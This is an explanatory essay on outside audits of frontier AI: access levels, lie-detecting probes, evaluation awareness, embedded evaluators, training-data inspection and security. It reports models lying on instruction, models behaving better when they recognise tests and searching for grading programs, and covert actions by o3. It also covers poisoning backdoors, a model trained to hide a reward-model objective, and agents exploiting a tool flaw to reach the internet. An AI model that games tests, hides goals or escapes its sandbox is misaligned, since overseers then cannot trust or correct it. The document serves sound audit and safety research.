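In the second task, a company falsifies the evidence. When the auditor asks how a classifier treats one case, the company returns the classifier's response to a similar case that gets the opposite verdict. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. A probe given only the verdict scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because either verdict looks plausible by itself. On average, access to the raw score behind the verdict added 0.08, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first internal layer added another 0.05. The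 first layer is nearest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the case the classifier actually processed.

The auditor can do nothing here without access, but may still fail with it. With the improvements combined, the average score is only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with very few queries or very small probes. A simpler remedy would be to let auditors run the classifier themselves, so that the company could swap the answers only by supplying the wrong classifier.

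The third task uses four language models with published weights (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), each with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and in some cases the model also had a hidden instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered wrongly with the instruction but judged the same statement correctly without it. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the average AUROC.

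| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer did slightly better than an auditor with 30 times as many transcripts and no internal access. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a company could give auditors most of the benefit of white-box access by opening a small part of the model.

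However, the results varied considerably between models. A probe that saw only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule that suits one company's model might therefore be too strict or too lax for another's.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions and contradicting the model's usual description of itself. In a third kind, the model changed its answer under pressure, and the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access and more transcripts sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies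 they trained on. The poor results on unfamiliar lies are discouraging for audits of frontier models, where the most worrying lies may be of a kind nobody has seen.

### From small models to frontier audits

The classifiers in the first two tasks each take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 weights, while a frontier model has many billions. Such small models can show why an audit needs a certain kind of information, because an auditor can estimate an average from outputs whatever the model's size, and a bare verdict looks just as plausible when a large model produces it. But small models cannot show how many queries an audit of a frontier model would take, or which of its layers would be most useful.

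The language models are more realistic, but they lied because researchers told them to, and the researchers knew the right answers. An auditor at a frontier company would have no labelled collection of lies that the model had told without being instructed to. Goyal and colleagues also needed complete access to measure how much worse the results are with partial access, so an outsider could not repeat the comparison on a closed model. Their charts show the best of 64 runs, which probably overstates how well the probes work, though a better method might achieve more with the same access. They did not test access to the weights, the training data or the company's records.

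Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, questioning a model may fail to reveal a backdoor even if the auditor knows all about the training data. Similarly, in Goyal's case of falsified answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the verdict. But Charnock and colleagues also accept partial trades, such as giving evaluators word probabilities so that they need fewer samples and less time. Their view therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. Such trades seem reasonable when an auditor is measuring an average, but not when the auditor is looking for something hidden.

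### Three access levels for the European Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code does not define what is appropriate for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (ALs) to match wording in the Code. The ALs define what an evaluator may see, whereas the AI Assurance Levels described earlier define how much confidence an audit can support.

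| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and brief statements about the company's own tests | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the company's test methods and the measured performance of its safety filters | A significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
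| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

Information about a model can matter as much as access to it. If a model fails to answer a question about pathogens, its standing instructions may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was instructed not to answer. The company's own test results would help evaluators see whether their findings were unusual. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful if OpenAI is honest and careful, but METR could not check it without seeing the results.

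The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run standard tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A low score may then result from a poor test rather than a harmless model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise warns that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously. A longer evaluation causes delay, and the company may change the model in the meantime and release a version the evaluators have not tested.

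The labels can also mislead, because Charnock and colleagues define them broadly. Their black-box methods include questioning versions of the model that do not refuse requests and reading the raw chain of thought. The grey-box methods include retraining the model on the evaluator's own data and viewing some internal activations.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with Miles Brundage's organisation AVERI, sets out a minimum list for access: raw chains of thought, retraining, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. Most of these would fit into AL2, although the title sounds like a demand for AL3. Companies and evaluators would probably avoid some arguments by negotiating over a list of tools instead of a label such as AL3.

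The proposal also bases the level of access mainly on how much more capable or risky the new model is. Goyal's results suggest that it should depend at least as much on what the evaluators want to find out.

### Risks outside the finished model

Evaluators who wait for a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved a prototype that OpenAI (2026) said was for internal research only, so these evaluators would never have tested it, however deep their access.

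Safety also depends on how people use and monitor a model. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had turned a tool for storing software into an improvised message board, and later used a flaw in that tool to reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor would need logs and conversations with staff to find out whether anybody reads such alerts.

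A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has described models that searched for the grading program during a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in experimental models.

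A simple calculation shows why this is a serious problem for audits that rely on outputs. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it suspects nothing, always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *s* of tests. The auditor will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

*r* × (1 − *s*).

If an auditor sees a model misbehave in 1 per cent of tests, the model may misbehave 1 per cent of the time and recognise no tests, or it may misbehave 10 per cent of the time but recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. More queries would measure the 1 per cent more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) therefore argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should design tests for models that may understand their situation and act strategically, and that game theory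 can help.

Deeper access gives auditors some ways to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In a joint experiment with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through a test, which an auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have done. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. These figures are not necessarily the rates in everyday use, but the first comparison suggests that an ordinary test could miss nearly half of the covert actions.

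Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned such a suspicion 0.8 per cent of the time, while probes of its internal activations found signs of one 6.5 per cent of the time. The second figure deserves some caution because researchers derived the probes from prompts they had chosen themselves, so the probes may work badly on unfamiliar cases, as Goyal's lie detectors did. Still, an auditor who could read only the reasoning would probably have underestimated how often the model suspected a test.

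### Apollo's case for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's. They could then compare a model with its earlier versions.

The earlier versions matter because a model may learn during training to hide a problem. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says that for a scheming model to pass every test, it would have to be good at choosing when to misbehave, and its overseers would have to be unable to understand its reasoning. If either condition failed, evaluators could find strong evidence of scheming. An earlier version might fail one even though the finished model meets both. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely, and thinks that even a plausible risk would justify checking.

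Apollo suggests starting with modest access. A company could run the evaluator's tests on intermediate versions of its model and send back the results. Letting evaluators question these versions directly would be more useful, because they could follow up on a surprising answer.

Evaluators could also review how staff changed the training when something went wrong. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions cheating, and engineers respond by training it on examples of more honest-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after 50 rounds the engineers may have taught the model to hide such thoughts, and someone who saw only the last version could not tell. With deeper access, evaluators would also inspect the training data.

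The main drawback of giving outside evaluators access is the risk to trade secrets. The company would also need staff to supervise and help them. Delay is a smaller problem, because evaluators can work while the company trains the model. Outsiders can hardly develop the necessary expertise without access, yet companies hesitate to give access to people without that expertise. Apollo also admits that nobody has yet seen a model become a schemer in ordinary development, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them.

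Embedding also suits only a few organisations, which Goyal and colleagues contrast with a larger group of auditors with less access but more independence. Thousands of outsiders with black-box access may find odd failures that an embedded team of six would not think of. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks companies to combine embedding with more public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

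OpenAI's first embedded assessments give evaluators less access than Apollo wants. The limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Besides the Apollo pilot, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to assessments by METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the insides of models. METR's first assessment will focus on one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

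### Matching access to the question

The table gives a rough judgement of the least access that could answer some common audit questions.

| Audit question | Least access that could answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool select one group less often than another? | Black-box, with many queries | The auditor needs a realistic sample of applicants |
| Can the model give dangerous help with a pathogen? | Black-box to prove that it can; a version without refusals, retraining and several weeks to argue that it cannot | A better method might still draw out the ability |
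| How often does the model give a rare forbidden answer? | Grey-box, with word probabilities | Long answers are hard to measure |
| Did the company pass on the model's real answers? | Permission to run the model directly, or access to its internal layers | The company might supply the wrong model |
| Does the model tell lies of a familiar kind? | Grey-box, with one internal layer | Results vary between models |
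| Does it tell lies of an unfamiliar kind? | Possibly no access is enough at present | Detectors transfer badly |
| Does it behave better when it recognises a test? | The ability to edit its reasoning or internal activations | The edits may have other effects |
| Did training teach it to hide a goal? | Earlier versions and training records | Nobody has a proven method |
| Did managers override a failed test? | Test logs and interviews, with no access to the model | The records may be incomplete |

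Companies are therefore right that some audits don't require access to a model's internals. But they have a much weaker case for refusing that access when they want an auditor to certify that a model has no hidden faults.

A blind trial would be the best way to settle most of the remaining dispute. A company could plant faults, such as a backdoor or a habit of lying about one subject, in some copies of a frontier model and leave other copies unchanged. Separate teams with AL1, AL2 and AL3 access would then have 20 business days to identify the faulty copies, and another black-box team would get ten times as many queries. Researchers have already run a smaller contest of this kind, in which a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team without them missed.

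If the black-box teams found nearly all the faults, companies could reasonably keep their models closed and offer auditors more time and computing power instead. If those teams missed most of the faults, outsiders should give little weight to a black-box audit that found nothing. The trial would be less informative about faults that arise naturally, because researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

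Embedded evaluators could help fill this gap by recording, for each real problem they find, the least access they would have needed to find it. The evaluators now starting work at Anthropic and OpenAI could produce the first such records within months.

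## What access to training data would require

An auditor who can search a model's training data may be able to find the cause of a fault that is nearly undetectable in the finished model. For example, a backdoor that only one prompt in a billion would trigger may come from a few hundred documents that all contain the same odd phrase. But training data are among the things companies disclose least, and lawyers suing a frontier company have searched its data more persistently than any other outsiders have.

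### What an auditor would look for

A model gets most of its knowledge from its pre-training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, code and pictures that can run to trillions of words. Companies download much of it with programs called crawlers and license some of it from publishers.

Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to shape how the model behaves. People write good answers or choose the better of two, other AI models grade answers, and the model practises tasks for which it receives a numerical reward.

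A company can train on the text of users' conversations, or treat a click on a thumbs-up button as a sign that the answer was good. Outsiders find it especially hard to tell what happens to this material. In August 2026 a proposed class action accused xAI of training its chatbot, Grok, on abusive sexual images that Grok had generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The accusation is unproven, and xAI's training records would probably settle it.

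In July 2026 a group of AI researchers told a US appeals court that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and contamination by test questions (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). A safety auditor would add two more items to that list.

| What the auditor looks for | Why it matters | Where it is most likely to be |
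|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted works | The company may have copied them without permission | Pre-training corpus |
| Personal data | The model may repeat somebody's address or illness | Pre-training corpus and users' conversations |
| Illegal images | Possessing them is a crime, and a model may learn to make more | Pre-training corpus of an image model |
| Test questions | The model may score well by remembering the answers | Pre-training corpus and practice tasks |
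| Dangerous technical material | The model may learn to help somebody make a weapon | Pre-training corpus |
| Feedback that rewards bad behaviour | The model may learn to flatter, cheat or conceal | Post-training data |

Some evidence suggests that removing dangerous material from training data works. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the corpus for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at the subject even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material. A company's claim to have filtered its corpus is therefore worth checking, particularly if the company plans to release the model's weights.

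Feedback data can do harm even when every item looks innocuous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed. An auditor would have had to notice that users tend to reward flattery, because no document in the data would have contained an instruction to flatter them.

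People have learned little by asking companies about their personal data. In 2024, researchers in California formally asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for any of the researchers' personal data used in training (UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, 2024). None of the replies addressed that request, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

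### How an inspection would work

Suppose a company says it removed detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens from its corpus, along with the questions from every test it reports.

The auditor would start with an inventory of data sources. For each source, the inventory should show where and when the company got the data, under what licence, and which models it trained on the data. The auditor would compare the inventory with the crawlers' logs, payments to publishers and the contents of the company's storage. A large folder of books found in storage but missing from the inventory would be an important finding.

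Companies discard much of the data they collect, so the auditor also needs records of the filtering. These include the rules, the counts before and after each filter, and some of the rejected documents. From them, the auditor might find that a filter for text about pathogens ran on web pages but not on scanned scientific papers, where the best instructions for producing pathogens would be.

The auditor then needs to search the full corpus for exact phrases, near copies and passages with a similar meaning. This is practical on a large scale. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and colleagues built tools that could count and search more than 35 terabytes of text, and used them on ten well-known collections. They found that about half the documents in one collection, RedPajama, were duplicates, and that several collections contained questions from important tests. A frontier company's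 corpus may be much larger, but the company also has far more computers.

Searches find only what somebody thought to search for, so the auditor should also read random samples. These are very good for measuring common kinds of content. A sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of the corpus contains personal data.

Random samples are hopeless for rare things. If a kind of document makes up a fraction *r* of the corpus, the chance that *n* random documents include at least one is

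1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If one document in a million is of a particular kind, an auditor must sample about three million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading them at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Yet a corpus of ten billion documents would contain 10,000 of that kind. A language model could read the sample much faster, but an auditor with that much computing power would usually do better to run a less demanding filter over the whole corpus and have the language model read the documents that the filter flags.

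In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models by adding 250 documents to the training data. The same number worked for every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one in a million of the largest model's training documents was poisoned.

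The auditor also has to find out how much the search misses, since it may overlook a translation or a badly scanned page. Reading unflagged documents helps less than one might expect, because even if three million of them were clean, the whole corpus could still contain nearly 10,000 that the search missed. Planting harmless imitations in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the search finds would probably work better.

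Post-training data need a different kind of inspection, in which the auditor would read the instructions given to human graders, compare the answers they preferred with those they rejected, and examine the programs that assign rewards. If a program rewards the model for passing a test and the model can pass by editing the test, training may teach it to cheat. Apollo Research's training-run assessments would cover much of this.

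### Proving that the data are the real ones

All this work is wasted if the company shows the auditor a cleaned copy of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to catch such a switch. The company hands over the training code, the data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then makes three kinds of check:

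1. **The order of the data.** The company has to derive the model's starting weights and the order of its data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint and reshuffles everything, so the company cannot easily invent a cleaner dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. **Recent memories.** A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The auditor tests a sample of documents to see whether the model's memory of each one jumps at the right checkpoint.
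3. **Partial retraining.** The auditor repeats the training between two suspicious checkpoints and sees whether the weights come out nearly the same.

For the second check, let *L*(*d*, *W*) be the model's error in predicting document *d* when it has weights *W*. Choi and colleagues measure how well the model remembers *d* by

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on documents kept out of training − *L*(*d*, *W*).

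If the company trained on *d* between two checkpoints, *M* should rise sharply from the first to the second and then fall slowly as the model forgets. If *M* does not rise, the company may have skipped the document or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data is enough, and the first two checks together add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original training. Retraining takes further computation, so the auditor can do it for only a few segments.

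Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and on published models with up to a billion. They caught a false record made by joining two separate training runs, and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. They could also tell when the company had left out some of the data it claimed to have used.

Secret additions to the training data are harder to catch, and they are usually what an auditor would worry about most. The auditor cannot test whether a model remembers a document that nobody has shown them. They can detect large additions, which move the weights too far, and confirm the suspicion by retraining, but small additions may go unnoticed. Retraining a few randomly chosen segments of the training run would probably catch additions spread across much of the run but miss a modest amount of data hidden in one or two segments. Inspecting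 only a few of a company's computer systems has the same weakness.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents. The auditor also needs access to the company's weights and data, and hardware to repeat parts of the training.

The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the data do not exist before training starts. This limitation has become more serious since 2023, as companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and many of the behaviors that worry auditors could arise during it.

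Later work has not closed these gaps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the opposite task, proving that a company did not use a given dataset, as unsolved. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a company show what data it trained on without revealing the data itself, but Charnock and colleagues also consider them too inefficient for very large computations.

For now, the best precaution may be to have an embedded evaluator record fingerprints of the data during training and later check that they match the files the company hands over. This would prevent the company from altering its records after a complaint, though a company determined to cheat could still train on other data.

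### Why outputs are a poor guide to the data

An outsider without access to the training data can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. If a chatbot recites several pages of an obscure novel word for word, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. But a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the novel, since models do not memorise most of their training data and companies train them not to recite. A model that can summarise the plot may have trained only on reviews of the novel.

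When it isn't obvious whether a model was trained on a text, researchers can use statistical tests known as membership inference attacks. Most assume that a model assigns a slightly higher probability to a text it was trained on than to a similar text it wasn't. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on models whose training data are public. In most settings the attacks did barely better than guessing. A large model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, so each has little effect on it.

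They also explained why some earlier tests had looked successful. Researchers had often compared old texts, which were in the training data, with texts written after the model's training ended. The tests may have detected only that one group was newer.

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) add that such a test cannot prove a model was trained on a particular text, even when it gives a strong signal. Measuring the test's false positive rate would require training a similar model without the disputed text, which is prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. An author can avoid this problem by hiding a random string of characters in a web page before a company collects it, then checking whether the model assigns that string a higher probability than similar strings, but this doesn't help with text that has already been published.

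### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows what outsiders can find when a dataset is open. A German nonprofit published it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the internet. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the LAION-5B dataset for images of child sexual abuse. He used scores supplied with the dataset to find links that probably led to sexual material. He then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and looked for other images similar to the matches. This spared the researchers from viewing the images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed the findings where it could.

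Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching works only on images that somebody has already reported. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 suspect links.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. An auditor sampling at random would have needed about 5.4 million pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The study was possible because Thiel used targeted search and, since the dataset was open, did not need anyone's permission. If a company's private collection contained the same images, nobody outside the company could find them, and the company itself might not have looked.

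### Anthropic's auditing game

The LAION study examined the contents of a dataset. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) tested whether access to data and weights helps people discover the objectives a model has learned.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during post-training. One supposed bias was giving higher grades to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of tricks.

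Four teams had three days to discover the model's objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, analysing the model's internal activations and provoking it into odd behaviour.

This is encouraging for deep access, but it's weak evidence about data in particular. Each team had either both the data and the weights or neither, and four teams is a very small sample. The game was also unusually favourable to searching the data, because the corpus contained documents that explicitly described the biases. If a real model learned to please its graders from millions of slightly careless grading decisions, there might be no such document to find.

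### Inspecting OpenAI's data under court order

Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have obtained access that no safety auditor could demand. In September 2024, a federal court in California approved rules for inspecting training data in a case brought by writers including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. OpenAI would provide the data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. The writers' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

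In a similar inspection in New York, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on which to search for their articles. After the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers said they could not use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. They had to redo about a week's work.

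The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing any files and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. Either way, an auditor who works on the company's computers needs a protected place to store results and a log that shows who changed what. The newspapers also argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data, which is true but would do little to reassure someone who doubts the company's answers.

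In November 2025, the New York court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A random sample that large would contain about 20 examples of anything that occurs once in a million conversations. The conversations show what the model said rather than what it was trained on, but they would also be useful to a safety auditor.

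Lawsuits are a poor substitute for audits of training data. Plaintiffs search the data for their own works, not for information about pathogens or for test questions, and most of what they find stays confidential.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

Companies have good reason to fear what an inspection might find. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company over its use of their books. The evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million digital copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

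That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. Many of the seven million files were duplicates or did not qualify for other reasons. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed around $72 billion. A jury might have awarded far less, but few companies would take that risk.

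It was the source of the files that proved costly, and that is the first thing an auditor's inventory would show. A company that had obtained files the same way might see good reason to refuse any audit that began with a list of sources. Companies might therefore be more willing to accept safety audits that left out copyright. An auditor doesn't need to know who owned the books to check whether the corpus contains test questions or instructions for growing a pathogen.

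### What the public summaries reveal

The European Union and California both require companies to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, lists twelve topics that a "high-level summary" must cover (FindLaw reproduces the text).

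| Question | EU summary | California's AB 2013 | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Large public datasets, and the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by amount of content; little about licensed or private data | Sources or owners of the datasets | A complete inventory, with dates and licences |
| How much is there? | One of three very broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in general ranges | Exact amounts, and how often the model saw each source |
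| Is a particular work in it? | Not stated | Not stated | Search over the full corpus |
| Does it include users' data? | Minimal information about data from the company's products | Whether it includes personal information | Samples, and records of who had opted out |
| Did the company remove illegal material? | A description of its measures | Whether and why it cleaned the data | Filtering records and fingerprint checks |
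| Does it include test questions or dangerous material? | No specific question | No specific question | Targeted searches |
| Is the account true? | The AI Office can check the form, but not work by work | No procedure for checking | Fingerprints, checkpoints and partial retraining |

The European template is the more informative of the two. A newspaper can look for its website among the listed domains, and a customer can learn which other companies' models produced any synthetic training data. But the template leaves out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer enquiries about unlisted websites.

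Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major company. Several major companies had released updated models since the duty to publish summaries began. The AI Office could not impose penalties until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the companies risked little by waiting.

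According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, California lawmakers considered requiring a description of each dataset but changed this to a summary, partly because a company's choice of datasets might itself be a secret. Such a summary can contain very little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long, covers all of the company's systems together, and names no dataset. It says that the systems use public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to trillions of tokens, and that some of the data "may be protected by copyright".

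OpenAI also says in the summary that it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. The date may refer only to systems the law covers, which are those released since 2022. An auditor could ask OpenAI whether this is the reason, which a reader of the summary can't do.

Other companies may well follow this example. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to base their own disclosures on the early ones.

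### xAI's challenge to the Californian law

xAI objected even to this requirement. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's attorney general, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The next day it published its own short summary, which it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them.

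xAI made three constitutional arguments. It said the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. As PPC Land (2026) reports, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not said what was distinctive about its own. He was not persuaded that the law was vague either, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

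xAI's free speech argument came closest to succeeding. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, and American governments can regulate commercial speech more easily than other speech. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, since the state had not yet shown that it was demanding no more than necessary.

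xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit court of appeals heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a decision may leave the main questions open.

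The case may matter less for audits than for public summaries. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from laws that make it report to the government. Under the precedent he relied on, the first kind faces stricter review unless the speech is commercial. A law that let an auditor search the data in confidence might therefore be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, even though the auditor would see far more than a public summary reveals.

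## Whether secrets can be protected without hiding the findings

An auditor who searches a company's records in confidence must keep the company's secrets and tell the public what the audit found. Locks, contracts and cryptography can help protect secrets, but they don't determine which findings count as secret. AI companies and their evaluators disagreed about that throughout autumn 2026.

### Keeping information safe during an audit

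In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven kinds. They wrote it for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators get, though the paper aims to make serious outside evaluation possible on a large scale. The table gives an example of each risk and a suggested safeguard.

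| Risk | How it might arise in an audit | A safeguard that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights from an auditor's computer | Keeping the weights on the company's machines |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone collects a huge number of answers and trains an imitation | Limits on queries |
| Model manipulation | Someone with permission to retrain the model plants a backdoor | A separate copy that the company deletes afterwards |
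| Safety bypass | A trick for defeating the safeguards leaks from an auditor's notes | Waiting to publish until the company fixes the flaw |
| Accidental exposure | An auditor sends a file to the wrong person | Company laptops that block copying |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals an auditor's password or key | Physical security keys |
| Access persistence | An auditor's account still works months after the audit | Accounts that expire automatically |

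METR has already had two such security incidents. In March 2026, someone compromised its credentials by stealing a key. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR had published its general approach to protecting confidential information just that February, so having a written policy did not guarantee security. It has since spent more on security.

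Hurel and colleagues also rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are based largely on experts' judgement, but a company can use them to match its precautions to the access it grants instead of refusing all access. The paper draws on standard security principles, such as ending access on a fixed date and showing people only what they need to know. The need-to-know principle suits auditors badly, because they often cannot say what they need until they have found a first clue. If they have to justify every file request in advance, they will mostly see the files the company expected them to request.

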